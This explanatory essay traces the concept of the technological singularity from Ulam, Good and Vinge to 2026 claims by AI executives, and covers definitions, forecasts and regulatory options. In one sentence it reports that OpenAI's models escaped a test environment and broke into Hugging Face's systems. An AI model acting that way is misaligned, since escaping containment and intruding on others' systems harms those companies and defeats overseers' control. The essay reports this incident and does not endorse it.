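# The technological singularity: what it means and what it implies about regulation

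## Where the term came from and the words needed to discuss it

The term "technological singularity" most commonly refers to the creation of intelligence greater than that of humans. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. For most of its history, it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists, who expected the event to be decades away. In 2026, leaders of several large AI companies began to describe it as already under way. People who expect the singularity have long disagreed about regulation. Some want governments to restrain AI research, while others think restraint would be useless or harmful.

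People who debate the singularity often treat three separate questions as one: what the word means, whether the event will happen, and what governments should do about it. A person can understand the term without having settled the other two questions.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" about technology is in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about the quickening pace of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the remark one sentence and no quotation marks, so nobody can tell how much of the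 wording is von Neumann's. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. It follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science, and it reads as a comment on history speeding up.

The idea that machines might overtake their makers had a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959, in which machines cleverer than people design machines cleverer still, and in 1965 he named it the intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but most of the paper presents a theory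 of how assemblies of brain cells carry meaning. Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and declined to predict the design of later ones because machines would be designing them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the word and the mechanism together. His first attempt was an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The pseudonymous blogger Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, dates the term's present technological sense to that piece. Vinge then explored the idea in novels. In the stories that became *Across Realtime*, a few people emerge from sealed bubbles of stopped time to find that everyone else has vanished.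 They work out that inventions that once took years had been arriving in months, then in days, until the record ended.

Vinge made the term famous with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper given in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) traced the idea through Ulam's sentence and Good's passage, quoting both, and later accounts repeat this history. Vinge acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge also wrote that it would be surprising if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

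### What the metaphor borrows

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The function 1/*x* has one at *x* = 0: its values grow without bound as *x* approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. "Essential" is a technical word too. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behavior on the way to that point doesn't show where it will settle. Ulam may have had this in mind. A page later, the memoir likens von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, a method that fails at a singularity.

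The mathematical meaning of "singularity" is stricter than the way most people use the word. Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. To reach infinity at a finite date, a quantity must grow faster than exponentially. If a quantity *x* grows at a rate equal to its own square, for example, then *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which has no finite value when the time *t* reaches *T*. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", which is not a singularity in this strict sense. As a metaphor, the word has the looser meaning of a point beyond which forecasters can no longer follow a trend.

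The metaphor comes from the physics of black holes. According to general relativity, matter at the centre of a black hole reaches a density at which the theory's equations no longer work, and physicists call that centre a singularity. Around it lies the event horizon, a boundary from which no light returns to an observer outside. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the power to predict would both fail at the singularity, and attributes the metaphor's appeal to this failure. Vinge gave the same reason for choosing the word, saying in a remark preserved by Elon University that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, draws a further comparison with the way someone falling into a black hole can cross the horizon without noticing anything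 change. These comparisons explain the claim but don't support it, because the failure of equations inside a collapsed star is no reason to think that forecasts about machines must also fail.

### From a futurists' word to a headline

By the end of the 1990s, people were already using the word in senses other than Vinge's. Brand found that many used it as shorthand for technologies speeding up and converging. Nanotechnology enthusiasts expected the turning point to be a tiny machine that could copy itself, while others expected biotechnology and computing to fuse, or the internet to become conscious. Some called the event the "techno-rapture" and put it at about 2035. The religious overtone also drew mockery, as in the phrase "the Rapture for nerds", which the SF Encyclopedia traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*.

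The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated from long-term trends of accelerating change to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, a merging of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

Two organisations then used the word for different purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, and gives the institute's aim as lowering the risk that such an explosion causes a catastrophe. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Singularity University, which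 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in 2009, taught executives and others to apply fast-growing technologies to the world's problems.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did much to bring the term back. In a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. In January 2026 Elon Musk named 2026 the year of the singularity in a post cited in Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the singularity's "foothills". In a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) brought the remark into the general news. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of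 another company, Hugging Face.

The claims continued in October, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859, found with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

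These speakers used the term for different concepts. ABC News explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes it as AI development outpacing human control. El Cronista described a scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technology. A machine could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives had defined the term, which is a fair criticism of the July remarks.

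### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* sets the threshold at matching or exceeding people on most cognitive tasks. The comparison is with people in general, so a system could qualify without being better than the best specialist in any field.

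Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some definitions are looser. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), for example, defines it as AI with intellect beyond human capability, without specifying how far beyond or in which fields. Superintelligence is a kind of mind, whereas the singularity is an event, but people who announce that one has arrived usually announce the other at the same time, as Musk did.

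Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam calls it a checkable threshold because a system either does this or does not. But the article's own evidence suggests a more gradual process. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and teams of Claude agents had outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In a 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" of the process. How much of the work AI must take over before it counts as recursive self-improvement is a matter of judgement.

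An intelligence explosion follows if the loop of self-improvement runs fast and each advance speeds up the next. Self-improvement does not guarantee one, because each advance might instead make the next harder to find. Progress would then be steady or slow down, even with machines doing all the research.

### The range of regulatory positions

Regulation here means binding rules made by governments. Proposals for AI fall along a range, from the lightest to the heaviest:

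- No new rules. AI companies answer only to laws that already bind everyone, such as those on fraud, product liability and computer crime.
- Disclosure. Companies must report certain things to the government or the public, for instance the tests they ran or the accidents they had, and may otherwise build what they like.
- Testing and licensing. A system must pass an examination, or its maker must hold a permit, before release or even before training.
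- A temporary pause. Work above some level of capability stops for a fixed time or until some condition holds.
- A ban. The law forbids a kind of system outright, with no date for lifting the prohibition.

Real proposals often fall between these steps. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to share their models with the federal government for evaluation before wide release. This resembles testing, but it isn't binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ABC News the same month that the government should be able, "in a narrow way", to block the deployment of unsafe technology, which is close to licensing. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare the means of slowing AI development, without asking them to use those means yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further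 in November, calling for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Whether a cap is regulation depends on who enforces it.

Asking whether someone is for or against regulation is therefore too coarse. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, supported both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in a sentence quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Someone else might want compulsory disclosure but oppose licences because they think licences shut out small firms. A third person might want to ban superintelligence but leave alone the chatbots and coding tools now on sale. The order of severity can also mislead, because a ban on a machine that nobody can yet build may cost today's companies less than needing a licence for everything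 they sell.

People who took the singularity seriously have held very different positions on this range. Good wanted the machine built early. Vinge thought that laws against it would only put someone else ahead. Brand hoped humanity would avoid the event, and wanted early warnings and correctives. Altman and Clark both think it has begun, but Altman expects it to be "hugely positive" for the world, while Clark asked the officials in Bangkok for "unusual and serious rules". They may disagree because they mean different things by the word, or they may share a meaning and differ over how the event would unfold or what is worth protecting when it does. The question is whether accepting the concept of a singularity, by itself, commits anyone to a position on the range.

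## The singularity as intelligence greater than human

The core definition of the singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than human, but writers word it differently. Depending on the wording, the singularity has already happened or may be decades away.

The oldest version is Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Vinge's 1993 paper moved the emphasis from the machine to its arrival. Vinge wrote that the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" would cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of new technology that nobody would properly absorb. A world with fusion power and cures for most diseases, but no mind better than a human one, would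 not have gone through a singularity in Vinge's sense.

The shortest definition is the Singularity Institute's, which the website Explaining the Future gives as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reproduced a longer passage in which the institute says that humanity will become able to create such intelligence and calls this event the "Singularity".

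The singularity is an event, and intelligence greater than human is its cause. People often call the intelligence itself the singularity, for instance when they ask what the singularity will want, though an event cannot want anything.

It is less clear how long the event lasts. Where Vinge's paper gives dates, "this event" means the creation of greater intelligence, but a few paragraphs later it means the upheaval that follows. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Singularity Institute, wrote of "a chain of events" leading from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. Such a chain can be under way for years. Altman's remark about being in the singularity makes sense only if the word covers a long process like this, since the first creation of a greater intelligence either has happened or has not.

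### Greater than whom, and at what

"Greater than human" does not specify which humans, so it could refer to very different standards. If someone could score every person on every kind of mental work, a machine might beat the average score, the highest individual score, or the result that all people could achieve by working together.

Good's phrase "any man however clever" means that the machine would have to surpass the best person in every intellectual field. No human has ever met that standard, since the best physicist alive is not also the best diplomat and the best novelist.

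Other writers require intelligence greater than that of humanity as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chain of events ends with systems whose abilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole". Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to exceed the sum of human brainpower, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, and says that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity". A mind that outperformed every expert would still be only one worker, compared with millions of human researchers. But that gap might close quickly, because software can be copied. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, points out that each copy of an artificial mind could start fully developed, with everything its predecessors had learned.

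The phrase also leaves open what the machine must be better at. Good required it to be better at all intellectual activities. Vinge's 1993 paper set no such condition, but his later definition, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), describes creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Yudkowsky writes of technology breaking "the upper bound on intelligence" that has held for tens of thousands of years. That description suits a single quantity with one upper bound. If a machine can be brilliant at proofs and poor at judging what a colleague wants, there are many upper bounds, and it may break some of them years before others.

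Bostrom's definition of superintelligence settles more of these points than Vinge's 1993 wording. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He leaves open what the mind runs on and whether it is conscious, while Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake".

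Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has also shifted, from "every significant cognitive domain" in 2009 to only "many" domains in a later version. Bostrom concedes that the later version is vague, as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks noted in a lecture at Gresham College in London (Wilks (2019) quotes the wording). All these versions require more than a mind slightly better than a human one, so on Vinge's 1993 wording the singularity could happen before any superintelligence existed.

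### Vinge's four routes

The core definition does not mention AI. Vinge's 1993 paper lists four ways in which technology might produce a superhuman mind:

- Engineers may develop computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
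- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

People remain part of the superhuman mind in every route except the first, which is why Vinge's later definition says "create (or become)". He called combining people and machines intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely easier to achieve than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

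In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) revised the list. He dropped the separate entry for biology and added "Digital Gaia", which covered tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everyday objects. He also noted that the routes that rely on people are limited because there are only a few billion humans to connect, while the machine side of a network can keep growing.

In 2026 nearly everyone who uses the word "singularity" has AI in mind, but the core definition doesn't require AI. A gene therapy that made its patients far cleverer than anyone now alive would also bring about the singularity.

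### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to be superhuman. One, which he called "weak superhumanity", is human thought at a higher speed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors, so the prisoner could plan an escape for what felt like years while the captors exchanged a few remarks. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time; at the same ratio, three weeks would be about 57,000 years to the mind itself.

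"Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of thinking, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. As a comparison, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, but the dog would presumably still not understand a contract. Similarly, a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that no human could reach in any amount of time.

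The comparison with a fast dog shows that speed doesn't always make up for a lack of ability, but it doesn't show that other minds could exceed ours as far as ours exceed a dog's. People can use language and writing to store results and build on them, and a thousand years of science has produced ideas that nobody at the start could have followed. A human mind with a thousand years to think might surpass an ordinary person by much more than the fast dog surpasses an ordinary dog. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, but that better designs and learning methods, though harder to predict, may matter more.

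Whether a mind that is merely faster than a human's fits the core definition depends on how one measures intelligence. It far surpasses every human if the measure is results per week, but it may only be at human level if the measure is the hardest problem it can ever solve.

### Chess engines, companies and people with computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another IBM machine, Watson, beat the best human players of the quiz game *Jeopardy!* in 2011. An introduction for newcomers, *FAI FAQ draft what is the singularity*, recounts both victories but states that computers "remain far short of human intelligence". The victories don't amount to a singularity because the term means more than superiority at one task, which even pocket calculators have in arithmetic.

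A company or a state is a harder case, because it can do many things that no individual can. The sociologist James Hughes argued at the 2007 Singularity Summit that organisations are a form of greater-than-human intelligence, since they have memory and intentions, draw boundaries around themselves, divide and reproduce. Yet in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) also allowed that their intelligence might be "cockroach-level". Both claims can be true only if an organisation can achieve more than any person while having very little mind of its own.

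Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition because they "are not intellects" and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. The first reason assumes the point that Hughes disputes. As an example of the second, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, also observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them.

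An organisation is no better than its best member at tasks where a single mind has to hold the whole problem at once, so it does not beat the best person in every field. Hughes could reply that a company can send its best talker to a meeting, but the company then talks only as well as that employee. This limit seems a sufficient reason not to count organisations as greater-than-human intelligences. Counting them would also put the singularity thousands of years in the past, when the first states formed, and Vinge was plainly forecasting something new. If the standard is instead to exceed humanity as a whole, organisations do not qualify, because no group of people can outdo everybody.

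Vinge's idea that a network could become more intelligent than humans is close to Hughes's view. Vinge suggested treating a team linked by good software as a "combination organism", and Hughes cited Google, which gathers what billions of people know, processes it and returns it to them. Unlike Hughes, Vinge requires the network to "wake up", but neither writer offers a test for that.

A person working with a computer raises the problem on a smaller scale. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence, but he did not conclude that the singularity had arrived. A reader commenting on the newcomers' introduction called it "silly and irrelevant" to compare machines with unaided humans, since people have not designed computers on their own for decades. The reader expected the human share of the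 work to shrink gradually, without a moment when machines take over.

On that view, the singularity may have no date. But one can still judge whether the machine itself is superhuman by asking what would happen to the work if the person left. If the person had been using a spreadsheet, nearly all the work would stop. If the work continued at almost the same level, the machine would be the superhuman part.

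### The threshold in late 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that AI has passed human ability in at least one area. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. It describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that AI had helped to solve since September.

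Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. In the announcement, which the blogger Zvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had joined two ideas from a simpler setting and "guided us to the right situation", after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof but has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era", as its president put it in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No unaided mathematician has yet finished a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate draft of more than 900 pages, but he says it is far from ready.

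No human yet fully understands the proof, but this does not establish strong superhumanity, because a text of 17 million lines would be hard to understand even if people could grasp every idea in it. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of an older human one and expects others to simplify it massively. If they do, the achievement will look more like a result of speed and persistence than of a kind of thinking people are incapable of.

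Outside mathematics the record is uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the company's own supporting software and 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the test's organisers as saying that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles are not open-ended like the real world. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown was right to limit the claim to some domains. Zvi's review of the model, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This weakness counts against the model under Bostrom's definition, which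 includes wisdom and social skills.

In forecasting, too, the best people were ahead of AI for a long time. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in four successive quarterly contests up to mid-2025, three of them by statistically significant margins, and still led every individual bot on a 2026 leaderboard. The leaderboard predates the models released that autumn, which may have closed the gap.

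The weakest results come from robotics. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models direct a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. All nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 trials with a dishwasher.

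These failures may not bear on the definition. Good and Vinge wrote of intellectual abilities, so a machine could in principle bring about the singularity without being able to load a dishwasher. Some of the trouble also comes from the controls. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra went from standing bottles upright in five attempts out of ten to ten out of ten after the group Robocurve gave it better control software, with no change to the model. A person who had to move a robot's fingers by writing code might also drop dishes. The results are still evidence against the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything.

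The table applies these findings to the possible readings of "greater than human".

| Greater than | At one task | At most mental work | At all mental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | Met decades ago | Probably met | Not met |
| The best person in each field | Met in chess in 1997, and since then in parts of mathematics | Not shown | Not met |
| All of humanity together | Arguably met by the Riemann proof | Not met | Not met |

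"Arguably" is there because a mathematician guided the Riemann proof and because Claude had learned from the mathematics that people had already written down. Good's definition, Bostrom's from 1998 and Vinge's from 2007 belong in the middle row, at or near the right-hand column, and present AI doesn't satisfy them. Vinge's 1993 wording doesn't specify a row or column, so someone can cite the Riemann proof to claim that greater-than-human intelligence exists. It is not yet known whether mathematical skill carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

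### When the stricter readings might be met

In 1993 Vinge forecast that the singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030, and his forecast hardly changed over the next 25 years. He called it reasonable again in notes from 2003 and stood by it in a 2010 talk. In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he still expected the singularity by 2030, if it was possible at all and no catastrophe ended civilisation first. But his definition had changed by 2010, when he applied the same dates to creatures superior to humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, a much bolder prediction than his original one.

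Most experts expect AI to take longer to meet even a lower standard. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the comparison is with a very good professional rather than the best, a system could meet this standard and still fall short of Good's definition. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 2047.

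These dates are probably too late. The institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Yudkowsky noted in November that, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it to remain unproved until 2035.

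Enthusiasts, by contrast, have predicted greater-than-human intelligence too early. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge repeated a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. The period in which Vinge expected it to arrive ends in four years.

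## Other meanings: accelerating change, unpredictability and self-improvement

Many people use the word "singularity" mainly to mean something that might lead to the arrival of a greater intelligence or follow from it. Some mean accelerating technological change in general. Others mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future, or a process in which machines build better machines. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

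### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) divided discussions of the singularity into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a much stronger claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up because technology helps people make more technology, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 rest on this strong claim.

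History does not clearly support the strong claim. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes how Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same turning points in evolution and human history. Modis, who collected them, fitted an S-shaped curve and placed the present near its midpoint, where change stops accelerating. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of such shifts doubles every decade. The economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years fitted three long periods of steady exponential growth separated by fairly sudden jumps, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Sandberg warns that lists of turning points are easy to cherry-pick, and that recent events look more dramatic because people know more about them.

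The second school is the prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a world with better minds would differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after the creation of greater intelligence is completely unpredictable. For instance, a person would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. Yudkowsky attributes the idea to Vinge and calls it the original meaning of "singularity".

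However, the chess example does not support the strong claim. Someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, a person who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve might correctly expect it to succeed without knowing how. How well people could predict the outcome would therefore depend largely on how well they understood its goals.

The intelligence explosion school argues that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that increases intelligence feeds back into itself. People with improved brains, for example, could design better improvements. In the strong version of this claim, the process works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, one improvement would start a chain of about ten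 before the process died out. If each led to 1.1 others, the fiftieth round would contain more than a hundred, and the rounds would keep growing. On this view, progress would come to depend on the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce superintelligence before reaching physical limits.

The three core claims support one another. If technology is speeding up, it will improve on human intelligence sooner than most people expect. Smarter minds would make the future stranger than better gadgets could. They would also be better at inventing things, which would speed up technology again.

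The strong claims about accelerating change, unpredictability and self-improvement conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the prediction horizon is absolute, nobody can make that forecast. If there is an intelligence explosion, progress will be much faster than forecast, because the old trend came from engineers thinking at human speed. The strong claims about the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, because saying that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

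A person can therefore reject one school and accept another. A long slowdown in chip-making would undermine Kurzweil's dates, but it would do less to weaken the idea of an intelligence explosion, which could come from better software. Muehlhauser and Salamon took the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously without assuming that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends would be exponential.

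### Definitions by Kurzweil, Wood and Sandberg

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Such a period can last for decades, unlike the single event of creating a greater intelligence. Kurzweil expects superhuman machines, but his definition doesn't require any mind to exceed a human one. A world transformed by cheap energy and an end to ageing could fit it, though Vinge would have called that a glut of new technology.

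The futurist David Wood combines several meanings. His definition, set out in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, has four parts:

- There is an unprecedented and radical break in human history.
- The emergence of AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans triggers it.
- Once the change starts, it takes a decade at most.
- Nobody can realistically foresee the outcome.

Wood's definition requires all four parts, so his singularity is less likely than one that requires only the second. If superhuman AI arrived and took forty years to change society, it would be a singularity under Vinge's 1993 definition but not under Wood's. Wood also rejects forecasts that extrapolate computing power to a date, partly because a software breakthrough can come at any time. He therefore accepts unpredictability and rejects the strong claim about accelerating change, as Yudkowsky's analysis requires.

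Wood anticipates the objection that it makes no sense to urge people to prepare for something unforeseeable. He imagines a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but the explosion will clearly be devastating. The comparison shows that people can know the scale of an event without knowing its details. But it assumes they already know the device is a bomb, while the prediction horizon is supposed to prevent them from knowing, among other things, whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

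Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Four are the creation of superintelligence and Yudkowsky's three schools. The other five are:

- Self-improving technology. Better tools help people to develop better tools, whether or not any of the tools is intelligent.
- A phase transition. Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells first joined into animals.
- A complexity disaster. A more connected world yields greater rewards but becomes less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently.
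- An inflexion point. Technological change reaches its fastest rate and then begins to slow.
- Infinite progress. Some quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, which hardly anyone believes will happen.

Some of these meanings are close to opposites. Accelerating change means ever faster progress, whereas an inflexion point is where progress begins to slow down. Sandberg cites an estimate by D. J. LePoire that physics passed its midpoint in about 1925, which would put the singularity in physics a century ago. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point as a mere definition because nothing of interest follows from it. Press coverage of Clark's lecture in Bangkok described the singularity as AI outpacing human control, a meaning on neither Yudkowsky's list nor Sandberg's. It concerns the relation between people and machines, and even AI less intelligent than humans could outpace human control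 if people used it carelessly enough.

### A growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^(1 + *a*)

Here *I* is the intelligence of the machines doing AI research, d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* sets the initial growth rate. Suppose *I* begins at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year. Intelligence then initially grows at 10 per cent a year, whatever the value of *a*.

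The number *a* measures the returns to intelligence, or how much a gain in intelligence helps produce the next gain. The percentage growth rate is *k* × *I*^*a*. If *a* is zero, the rate stays at 10 per cent for ever, because smarter machines do more research but the problems get harder to the same degree. If *a* is 0.5, machines that are four times as intelligent improve at 20 per cent a year. If *a* is −0.5, machines that are four times as intelligent improve at only 5 per cent a year, because the problems get harder faster than the machines get better.

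| Year | *a* = −0.5 | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

When *a* is zero, each doubling takes about seven years and *I* never becomes infinite. When *a* is 0.5, the first doubling takes nearly six years and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. For any *a* other than zero, the solution is *I* = (1 − *akt*)^(−1/*a*). If *a* is positive, this becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*ak*), which is a century when *a* is 0.1. If *a* is negative, the machines still improve themselves for ever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

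After ten years the three cases are still fairly close together, at 2.25, 2.7 and 4. An observer with imprecise measurements might be unable to tell them apart, even though one of them will reach infinity in another ten years.

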